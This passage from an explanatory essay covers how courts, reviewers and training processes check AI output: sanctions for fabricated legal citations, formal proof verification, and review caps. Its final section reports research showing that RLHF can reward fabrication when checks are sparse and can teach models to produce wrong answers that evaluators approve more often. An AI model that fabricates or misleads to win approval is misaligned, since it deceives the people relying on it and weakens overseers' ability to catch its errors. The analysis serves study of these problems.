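where *b* is the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fabrication, *q* is the chance that someone catches a bad brief, and *F* is the penalty. The table shows how high *q* has to be before a $600 check is worthwhile.

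| Error rate per citation | Chance that an unchecked brief is bad | Catch rate needed, $5,000 penalty | Catch rate needed, $50,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 98% | 12% | 1% |
| 1% | 45% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 6% | over 100% | 21% |

Better AI models weaken the threat of a penalty. At an error rate of 0.1%, a filer facing a $5,000 penalty saves money by not checking, even if opponents and judges catch every bad brief. The table also assumes that the filer's own check finds every fabrication. If it finds only 80%, a checked brief still has an 11% chance of being bad, and the catch rate needed in the middle row rises from 27% to 35%.

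Nobody knows the catch rate, but typical fines look too small to satisfy the formula. Charlotin's January 2026 entries include 22 lawyers and five payments, and the largest amount listed is $7,000. Even if all five payments had been that large and lawyers had paid them all, the average would have been about $1,600 per lawyer caught. At a 1% error rate, a fine of that size would justify checking only if someone caught at least 83% of bad briefs.

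Under Becker's model, a court could deter offenders cheaply with rare, very heavy fines, because catching more offenders takes time and money, while a judge can raise a fine at almost no cost. American judges have limited freedom to do this. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, for example, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi had to choose the least severe sanction that would deter.

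### What the model leaves out

For lawyers, the fine is often the smallest part of the penalty. In *Withers*, the judge fined four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500, removed all of them from the case, referred them for professional discipline, and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. If a lawyer would pay $50,000 to avoid all that, a 3% chance of getting caught is enough to make checking worthwhile. Courts also publish the lawyers' names, where clients can read them.

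A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know there is a risk. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a lawyer filed an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations were invented. He said he had not known that AI could fabricate legal authority. The court believed him but fined him $10,000. By 2026, judges had become less willing to believe this excuse. One of the lawyers in *Withers* claimed not to have known what a hallucinated case was, and the judge rejected the explanation.

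Other lawyers knew the risk and still didn't check. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* had attended training on AI, and her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. The lawyer in the Seventh Circuit's *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* had paid another lawyer to write the brief and assumed she had followed the rules. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* lists illness, family emergencies, assistants and IT problems among lawyers' explanations. Some of these fit Becker's formula, because a lawyer's hours are worth more when time is short. If two free hours are worth $2,000 to a lawyer the night before a deadline, a $5,000 penalty works only if the catch rate is at least 88%. Overconfidence fits less well, because an overconfident lawyer misjudges *b* or *q*.

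Self-represented litigants have no law licence to lose, and some cannot pay a fine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) describes a Michigan case in which a federal judge acknowledged that fining people too poor to pay court fees "may be ineffective". She therefore asked the plaintiffs what they spent on AI, and one reported $20 a month for ChatGPT. Other judges have been stricter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a judge in Illinois fined a self-represented woman $5,000 for repeated fabrications. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal.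 Losing the case penalises even people without money, but it is little deterrent to someone who expected to lose anyway.

### The inspection game

Becker's formula uses a fixed catch rate, but opponents decide whether to look for fabrications based on how often they expect to find one. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Suppose the opponent also pays $600 to check the brief and gains $3,000 from exposing a fabrication, through a fee award or a stronger position in the case. The error rate is 1% and the filer's penalty is $5,000. The table shows each side's average gain or loss.

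| | Opponent inspects | Opponent does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Filer checks | Filer −$600, opponent −$600 | Filer −$600, opponent $0 |
| Filer does not check | Filer −$2,264, opponent +$758 | Filer $0, opponent $0 |

If all filers checked, opponents would find nothing and stop inspecting. Filers would then stop checking, which would make inspection profitable again. The game settles only when each side acts often enough to leave the other indifferent:

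share of briefs that opponents inspect = filer's cost ÷ (*b* × penalty) = 27%

share of filers who do not check = opponent's cost ÷ (*b* × opponent's reward) = 44%

The penalty does not appear in the second formula. If it rises to $50,000, opponents need to inspect only 3% of briefs to keep filers indifferent between checking and not checking, and 44% of filers still don't check. Because opponents inspect less, the share of all briefs with an uncaught fabrication rises from 15% to 19%. Doubling the opponent's reward to $6,000 halves the share of filers who don't check, to 22%. Cheaper inspection also lowers that share. By this logic, the fee award in *Williams* does more to make filers check than a fine of the same size paid to the court, because it rewards opponents for inspecting briefs.

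Opponents respond to penalties less in practice than they do in the game. A lawyer who has to answer a brief reads its most important cases anyway, and some judges have clerks check every citation. To the extent that these inspections happen regardless of the penalty, Becker's version applies and a larger penalty makes more filers check. But as in the game, heavier fines give opponents no reason of their own to look harder.

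### Have penalties worked so far?

Judges have been raising penalties partly because they think lighter ones would not deter. In the *Withers* order of 8 June 2026, the judge wrote that "no lesser sanction" would deter. That is a prediction about other lawyers, and the case doesn't show that earlier penalties had failed. The judge cites two of her earlier orders against lawyers who misused AI, but she issued both on 19 December 2025, after the lawyers in *Withers* had filed their briefs.

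Several people failed to check even after a judge had caught them. One of the *Withers* lawyers apologised at a hearing in January 2026, then in March filed two documents in a Louisiana court that cited non-existent cases and statutes. The lawyer in *Perez-Castillo* replaced his brief after a warning from the judges but did not read the replacement, which still contained at least two invented quotations. According to *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026), the plaintiffs in that case cited at least four more non-existent cases less than 12 hours after the court's order about the first ones. Becker's model does not explain this behaviour well, because these people were almost certain to be caught and checking would have been far less of a burden than the likely penalty.

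These examples can't show how often penalties fail, because a lawyer who pays a fine and then checks every citation does not appear in the record again. Researchers could estimate the rate by auditing a random sample of later filings from the lawyers on Charlotin's list.

The fall in counted cases during 2026 is also ambiguous, because penalties, better models, fewer written decisions, and delays in finding recent cases may all have contributed. Comparing groups of filers would help separate these explanations. If penalties were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than cases involving self-represented litigants, whom judges usually treat more gently. Better models should have reduced both. Lawyers made up 42% of the American cases in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 data and about 40% in June 2026, which gives little sign that cases involving lawyers fell faster. But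 those figures are running totals from before most of the fall, so the comparison needs quarterly counts for each group.

### Oregon's price list

The Oregon Court of Appeals has come closest to setting fixed penalties. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, December 2025), it set a penalty of $500 per invented citation and $1,000 per invented quotation or false statement of law. The lawyer had cited two invented cases and attributed one invented statement of law to a real case, so the penalty was $2,000. The court considered these amounts reasonable at least for a first offence.

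A penalty per item gives a lawyer a reason to keep checking after finding the first error, but a lump sum may not. However, the amounts are low. At a 1% error rate, the 60-citation brief contains 0.6 fabricated citations on average, so the expected penalty is $300 even if the court notices every one, which is half the cost of checking. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the expected penalty is about $1,970 if the court notices every false citation, and checking is worthwhile if it notices at least 30% of them. For a careless lawyer with a good AI model, the per-item penalties add little to the other consequences of getting caught.

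The court has also reduced fines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces the decision in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, which involved at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. Under the price list, the fine would have been at least $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000, partly because the lawyer had responded to the court before *Ringo* set the prices. Having decided on a cap, the judges did not count the false statements of law. In May 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) fined a self-represented litigant $500 in total for a brief with several fabricated citations.

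Reducing penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes lowers the expected penalty for filing an unchecked brief, but it also gives a lawyer who discovers an error a reason to report it. The lawyer in *Doiban* ignored an email from the other side about the fabricated citations and did not correct them for seven months, until the judges asked about them in person. A reduction that shrinks with each week the lawyer waits would encourage earlier correction.

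It is too early to tell whether the price list has changed what lawyers do. The Oregon Court of Appeals' 2026 *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* reports an increasing number of filings with fabricated authority. But the lawyer in *Doiban* filed the brief in November 2024, more than a year before *Ringo*. In *Williams*, the court struck out the brief only 33 days after *Ringo*, after the opponent had already answered it, so the lawyers had almost certainly written it before the prices existed. A fair test would count only briefs filed since December 2025 and compare them with briefs from a state without a price list.

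### What a signature promises

Judges mostly base these penalties on the lawyer's signature. A lawyer who signs a brief already certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the claims. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated signing and filing false material as the violation, whether a machine or a person made the error. The court suspended two immigration lawyers, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

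The Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026) changed a statewide rule so that anyone who signs a filing explicitly represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers self-represented litigants. In a related order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) explained that it preferred one statewide approach to differing local requirements for disclosing and certifying AI use.

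Florida's new wording rules out an excuse that the city's lead lawyer tried in *Withers*. She first argued that she had not broken the federal rule, because her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited for them did not exist. The judge rejected this. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" also rules out citing a real case that does not support the claim. Oregon's notice is more specific and requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to verify that the cases exist, that the quotations appear in them, and that every paraphrase is reasonable in light of what the case says.

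The main benefit of a certification rule may be that people learn about the risk before they file, which could help self-represented litigants more than a larger fine would. The rule does not by itself make errors easier to catch, and lawyers can still sign without reading. In *Withers*, each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a local lawyer who also signed them. One local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. The judge fined both local lawyers $1,000, although neither had used AI or known about its use. Penalizing every signer makes the local lawyer more likely to check a filing before signing it.

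### Should opponents have to check?

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who miss the other side's fabrications. In *Noland*, the court ordered the losing lawyer to pay it $10,000, but the winning side asked for all its legal fees on the appeal and got none. The judges denied the fees because the winning lawyers had not alerted them to the fabrications and had not documented their fees. The case suggests that lawyers who miss fabrications may find it harder to recover their fees. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025), by an attorney at a legal technology company, draws a broader conclusion than *Noland* supports, that lawyers should manually verify every case, statute and quotation in an opponent's filing.

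Other judges have been readier to criticise lawyers for missing an opponent's false citations than to penalise them. In the Seventh Circuit's *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges wrote that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch two non-existent cases "gives us pause", though less than the original error did. In *Perez-Castillo*, the same court found 24 false or untraceable quotations and fined the lawyer who filed them $5,000. UIC Law Library reports that the judges also told the government's lawyer that its diligence could have been better and that exposing the errors would have strengthened its brief. A Minneapolis judge quoted by the ABA Journal held that lawyers must complete "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases, but did not penalise the lawyer who had failed to do one.

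In *Withers*, the city's lawyers cited four non-existent cases in two filings, and their opponents cited two in a reply to one of those filings. Neither side had warned the other before the judge ordered all the lawyers to explain. She fined them for their own filings, not for missing the other side's errors. Their clients were also affected, because she cancelled the trial and gave them 60 days to find new lawyers.

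The best argument for requiring opponents to check citations is that they often have the expertise and a reason to look. If they catch an invented case, it is less likely to end up in a judgment. They already have to read the important cases to answer the brief, so the extra work is in checking the routine citations. In *Dec*, the non-existent cases appeared in a section on the standard of review, which neither side disputed, so the opponent had little reason to look them up. In a New York case described by UIC Law Library, the city's lawyer had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

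A client who did nothing wrong would pay for those additional checks. In the inspection game, one brief in five contains a fabrication, so opponents who checked every brief would spend $3,000 for each fabricated one. Reading all 60 cases at 15 minutes each would cost a client another $4,500 per brief. A self-represented opponent may be unable to do the checks and, under Oregon's rules, can't recover attorney fees for time spent on them. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that penalising lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope".

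Paying opponents who find fabrications seems fairer than punishing those who miss them. It also gives opponents a reason to check the briefs most likely to contain errors. Checking that every cited case exists is a reasonable minimum where software makes it easy, but a duty to read every routine case would repeat work that the filer has already promised to do.

### Random audits by courts

Courts could also check a random sample of briefs themselves. In the inspection game, opponents have less reason to inspect once most filers check their work. A court can announce an audit rate and keep to it even when the audits find nothing, so filers cannot count on inspections becoming rarer. A heavier penalty then makes more filers check, as Becker's model predicts.

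Suppose opponents and judges already catch 10% of bad briefs, and an audit catches 95% of the bad briefs it examines. With a $5,000 penalty, the court would have to audit about 19% of briefs to raise the overall catch rate to 27%. At $600 per audit, that would cost about $115 per brief filed, compared with $600 if opponents had to check every brief. With a $10,000 penalty, auditing 4% would be enough, at about $23 per brief. The required audit rate depends heavily on the assumed 10%, but after the first few hundred audits the court could estimate that figure much better by checking which errors opponents had already reported.

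Random audits would also protect people without a lawyer whose opponents have one, and would cover requests that a judge decides without hearing the other side. They would add work for courts that already complain of too little time, although software could do the first search for cited cases that cannot be found. A clerk would have to confirm each suspected fabrication before a judge ordered anyone to explain it, because false alarms would otherwise burden many honest filers.

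An audit that only tests whether cases exist would encourage filers to check only that, and not whether the brief represents the cases accurately. The auditor could also read ten randomly chosen cases from each selected brief, at a cost of about $750. As in the earlier sampling example, the ten would include at least one of three bad citations 43% of the time. Even a high audit rate would probably not deter lawyers who file briefs they haven't read while a judge is already watching them. For those lawyers, suspension or a temporary bar protects the court more reliably than another fine.

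## Can AI output be made cheaper to check?

A court spends about $750 to read ten of the cases cited in a brief, and much of that goes to finding the right page of each opinion and reading around it. The lawyer who wrote the brief should already have known the page. The cost of a check depends partly on the form of the document, which the author controls, and courts can insist on a form that is cheaper to check. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 case in Ohio in which a lawyer left out page references and the federal court warned that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations".

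### Links and quotations

In an electronic brief, each of the 60 citations could link to the exact passage in a database that the author doesn't control. If the link opens, the case exists and the reader is on the right page. Copies supplied by the author wouldn't be enough, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of their invented opinions. The reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

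Software can compare a quotation with the opinion word for word, which people do badly. In one of Liu and colleagues' planted errors, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same, so a reader could easily miss the change, but a text comparison finds it immediately. The software has to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers legitimately use. An exact match shows only that the words appear in the opinion, and the judge may have been summarising an argument before rejecting it. A text comparison also can't catch false statements without quotation marks, like those in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

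The table shows how much time these changes could save in checking the 20-quotation brief from the six-hour example. It assumes a linked passage takes six minutes to read instead of 15, and comparing a linked quotation by eye takes one minute.

| Form of the brief | Do the cases exist? | Are the quotations accurate? | Do the cases support the claims? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citations | 2 h | 1 h 40 min | 15 h | 18 h 40 min |
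| Links to exact passages | seconds | 20 min | 6 h | 6 h 20 min |
| Links and software-matched quotations | seconds | seconds | 6 h | 6 h |

Links would also change which checks are worth doing. At $300 an hour, checking a routine case would cost $30 instead of $75. If the lawyer catches 80% of misrepresented cases, each check avoids an expected loss of $48, so the lawyer should check all 51 routine cases instead of none. A lawyer who reads only the linked passage might catch fewer, though, because whoever wrote the brief chose that passage, and the next page of the opinion may limit the rule. Reading only the passage is still worthwhile if the lawyer catches at least half of the misrepresented cases.

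Experiments suggest that people catch more errors when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong answers less often when its explanations were easier to check, and when they could earn more money. A maze is a favourable case, because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall.

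Whether the reader gets evidence or an argument also matters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to fact-check claims using either search results or an AI system's explanation. People given explanations were faster than those given search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. A link should therefore lead to the court's words, not to an AI summary of them.

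Neither experiment shows how many of 60 links a busy lawyer would open. Checking also takes time even when the sources are at hand. The annotators in Niwa and colleagues' study already had the relevant web pages and still needed three minutes per claim.

### Splitting an argument into parts

Links help when one passage supports one sentence, but a scientific paper's argument may depend on several results and on unstated assumptions. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph that connects claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions through relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer who doubts one claim can go straight to its evidence, and different reviewers can check different parts.

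The blueprint saves readers from reconstructing the argument, but they still have to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim and whether the author has left anything out. An argument can fail because of a missing assumption even when every part of its blueprint is correct. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

Blueprints also move work from readers to authors. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each careful reader 30 minutes, it saves time overall only if more than 20 people check the paper carefully. An influential medical trial may well have that many such readers, but a court brief usually has two or three. An AI system could write the blueprint in minutes, but then the blueprint may be plausible but wrong. Ma has built a prototype. A trial would have to measure whether reviewers who use it find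 more errors per hour.

### Machine-checked proof

For mathematics and some software, a computer can check every step of an argument. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. If the model invents a step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so even an unreliable model can produce a reliable proof.

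The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines, which would take a person 499 days to read at one line per second without stopping.

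Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel has checked every logical step of the proof. The work also exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were misprints, faulty tables or forgotten conditions, but in 34 places the team had to depart notably from the published proof. The most substantial problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a major component, which the team had to prove another way. Expert readers had not settled these problems in the published record in decades, so machine checking did more here than reduce the effort of an existing check.

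Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took people months of painstaking work to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### What a person still has to check

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended, which takes much less reading than checking the proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that is only a few lines long: every finite simple group belongs to one of the listed types. Most of the work is in the definitions behind those lines, which include 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern.

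Checking the proof would expose some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one exceptional group were too narrow, a real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel should reject any attempted proof. A definition that is too loose is more dangerous. If it classified every group as exceptional, the theorem would be trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

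A reviewer must also check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn added an axiom in order to state the theorem without proving it. That was sensible for this purpose, but the axiom would let Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so this check takes seconds if the reviewer remembers to do it.

Translation from published mathematics is hard to check in the same way. A team led from Tsinghua University has formalised four theorems leading to the classification. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) lists faithfulness to the original text among the project's four main difficulties. The team's system stops at doubtful passages and leaves the decision to a person.

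### Proofs about software

Software has no published theorem to compare with, so somebody has to decide what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that runs programs on random inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned these tests, which cover only the inputs they try, into proofs that cover every input up to a fixed size, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

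According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are about two test programs per library, and the proofs don't cover code that none of them reaches. The proofs concern compiled code and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't automatically carry over to the same library compiled for a laptop with an Intel processor. They also don't rule out a library returning the wrong answer without crashing.

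These guarantees are still valuable, because attackers often exploit memory errors. But the word "verified" means little until a reader knows which property the proof covers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers can state conditions that a result must satisfy and a verifier tries to prove them. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method on a standard set of small programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on the result. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer would be right.

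A condition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the only condition is that the result must not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separate specification. That figure overstates the problem, because a condition written directly into the program can be just as meaningful. A better measure is how often verified programs fail hidden tests. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program had to refer to a specification, yet 11.5% failed on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Faulty specifications probably explain many of these failures, though mistakes in the tests or in the conversion to another language could also cause them.

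AI systems make mistakes when writing specifications as well as programs. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a test of AI-written verified code, a program takes a number *k* that may be as large as the number of distinct elements in a list. The AI-written specification required *k* to be smaller than that number, so a proof based on it would not cover the case where the two are equal.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells this kind of work, but Vempaty and colleagues' results support their conclusion. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but does not take the phrase "formally verified" as a reason for confidence, because people use it to mean very different things.

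Software can also help with the remaining check. A reviewer can run a specification on a few examples with known answers and see whether it accepts the right result and rejects a wrong one. Testing whether it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would expose the weak condition. The examples catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, but reading a specification and trying ten examples takes far less time than reading the proof.

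### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

Computer scientists have also found a way to make spot checks of a proof almost as good as reading all of it. If one step of an ordinary 1,000-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks ten random steps has a 1% chance of finding the error.

Now suppose the reader could toss a coin for each of the 1,000 steps to decide whether it goes into a set, and then ask whether the set contains an odd number of wrong steps. If the proof is correct, the answer is always no. If one step is wrong, the answer is yes whenever that step is in the set, which happens half the time. The chance is also one-half if several steps are wrong, because the coin toss for the last wrong step decides whether the total is odd or even. Ten such questions, each about a new random set, would miss a false proof once in 1,024 attempts on average.

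A probabilistically checkable proof lets a reader answer questions like this with little work. The author rewrites the proof in a longer form that stores many combinations of its symbols, so that the reader can work out each answer from a few entries. The author could cheat by filling in false entries, so the reader also tests whether randomly chosen entries agree with one another. A single wrong step in the proof affects a large share of the possible checks, so a few random checks are likely to find it.

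Storing every combination would be impossible, because 1,000 steps have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets. In 1992 Arora, Lund and colleagues proved the PCP theorem, which shows that an encoding of manageable length is enough. The number of symbols the reader must read does not grow with the length of the original proof. In some versions, the reader looks at three bits and has almost a one-half chance of catching a false proof. Repeating the check 20 times, for a total of 60 bits, reduces the chance of missing a false proof to about one in a million.

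Errors in ordinary prose do not spread this way. An invented case in a brief affects only one of 60 citations, so a small random sample will probably miss it. Nobody can rewrite the brief as a probabilistically checkable proof, because the encoding requires exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and no such rules determine whether a court's opinion supports the sentence that cites it. The method also does not check whether the formal statement is the right one. Debate between AI systems is similarly meant to make ordinary arguments easier to check, by having an opponent point the reader to the weakest step.

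### Public access to legal data

A link or a quotation match is useful only if the reader can open the source. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page, and the official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. Gaps in the available records make citations harder to check. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, CourtListener could not find 132 correct citations. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them through other searches and left 33 undecided. With a complete database, one lookup per citation would have settled whether the case existed.

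In their shorter account for Princeton's technology policy centre, Liu and colleagues propose that courts provide free access to all opinions in their official form, with page numbers. Canada's free database, CanLII, comes close, because its coverage is generally complete for decisions after 2001. But it doesn't allow AI agents to search it automatically, so independent developers can't build a citation checker on it. Checking citations cheaply on a large scale requires free access for software as well as for human readers.

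The Princeton researchers also suggest that courts screen documents when people file them, and cite a tool that Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced to find defects in requests for default judgments. If the screen ran before filing, a self-represented litigant could correct an invented citation before anyone else spent time on it. The researchers also want courts to explain the risk in their guides for people without lawyers, and AI companies to build citation checks into their free products.

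Public data mainly helps with the first two steps of checking. CourtListener, for example, does not show whether a later court has overturned a decision, and someone still has to read the opinion. Access also affects whether penalties are fair. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people who can't afford a lawyer may stop using AI, while professionals with database subscriptions continue to use it.

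### Limits on what reviewers receive

Cheaper checks can't keep up indefinitely if the number of documents keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the problem with a simple condition:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of documents submitted in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If the total load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, cutting the time per document by a fraction σ postpones overload by

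ln(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ ln 1.3 years.

Links and quotation matching cut the brief's checking time from 18 hours 40 minutes to six hours, a reduction of 68%. By this formula, they would give the court 4.3 more years, compared with 2.6 from doubling the number of reviewers. The weakest part of the argument is the formula's assumption that growth never slows, but sudden jumps do occur. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before.

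Naito therefore proposes a cap on the total load that an institution accepts for review. Each submission gets a score based on countable features, such as pages, patent claims and references, and an applicant who exceeds the limit has to wait. Nobody has to judge the content to apply the cap. In simulations with assumed values, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. This advantage disappeared in most of the simulations if the cap's effect faded within about six years. Some institutions already have simpler limits. According to Naito, arXiv now allows each submitter two papers a month.

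The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program built into a great many devices, shows what happens to a small team without such protection. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, and it went on to confirm 87 vulnerabilities and pay out more than $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would stop at the end of January 2026. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had dropped from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, as the team received large numbers of poor reports, many of them apparently written with AI. Curl still accepts reports, but Stenberg hoped that fewer people would send in badly researched ones without a reward.

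The main objection to such limits is that they also keep out good work. The payments attracted skilled researchers as well as careless ones, and some of the skilled ones may now spend their time elsewhere. If a cap turns away half of all reports regardless of content, and good reports are as likely to exceed it as bad ones, half of the real flaws go unreported. A ban on AI-written reports would have the same problem, since Claude found long-standing bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

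Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, and that well-resourced applicants who get around the limit at least pay for the reviewers' time. This is a reasonable answer for patents, where a delay of months is often tolerable, but a much weaker one for courts, because a tenant who waits three months to contest an eviction has already lost the home.

A refundable deposit would distinguish better between good and bad submissions. Suppose a reporter pays $50 and gets it back if the flaw is real. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time loses $10 per report on average, while someone who is right 2% of the time loses $49. But a deposit still deters beginners and people for whom $50 is a lot of money. A project could instead ask for evidence that a machine can check, such as a short program that triggers the flaw. Maintainers could run it in isolation and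 start with the reports whose programs work. An honest reporter would need to put in some effort but no money, although flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as a weakness in the design of a security feature, would be read last.

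## What does a model learn when only part of its output is checked?

A deposit discourages careless reports because people expect to lose it if they submit one. Developers also use rewards and penalties to shape language models, but these work without anyone anticipating them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as software tests, replaces the ratings. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

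Training a model on raters' scores can reinforce errors that the raters miss. If a rater misses an invented citation, the answer scores as well as if the citation were real, and training makes similar answers more likely. One missed error in training can therefore affect many later documents, rather than the single case affected by a missed error in a brief.

### When fabrication pays

Suppose a reviewer examines a share *s* of a model's claims and has a detection rate of *d*. A false claim earns *b* if nobody notices it and costs *F* if the reviewer does. Its average reward is

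(1 − *s* × *d*) × *b* − *s* × *d* × *F*.

Leaving the claim out earns nothing, so a false claim pays when

*s* × *d* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *F*).

If an undetected fabrication earns 1 point (*b* = 1) and a detected one loses 4 (*F* = 4), training discourages fabrication only when the reviewer catches more than 20% of fabricated claims. A reviewer who checks a quarter of the claims and notices 60% of the false ones among them catches 15%. A fabricated claim then earns 0.25 points on average, so training makes fabrication more common. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to check more than a third of the claims, or the developer would have to raise the penalty above 5.7 points.

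The formula resembles Becker's for people who file briefs, but it assumes that training responds to the average reward, which is reasonable over thousands of small adjustments. It also assumes that unchecked claims receive the full reward. A developer can instead train only on the claims that the reviewer examined. If the reviewer picks them at random, *s* drops out of the formula, and a 60% detection rate is well above the threshold, but the other three-quarters of the output contributes nothing to training.

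The formula also assumes that the model has no true claim it could make as easily. If the reviewer never flags true claims by mistake, a true claim always gets the reward *b*, and a false claim gets less on average as long as the reviewer catches some errors. Even rare checks therefore favour a real case over an invented one when the model can produce both equally easily. The threshold matters when the model has no suitable case to cite and must either invent one or say nothing.

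### More convincing wrong answers

The detection rate may also change. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to notice. In one task, 35 evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators saw answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

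The table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not approve, which is roughly their detection rate.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
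| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

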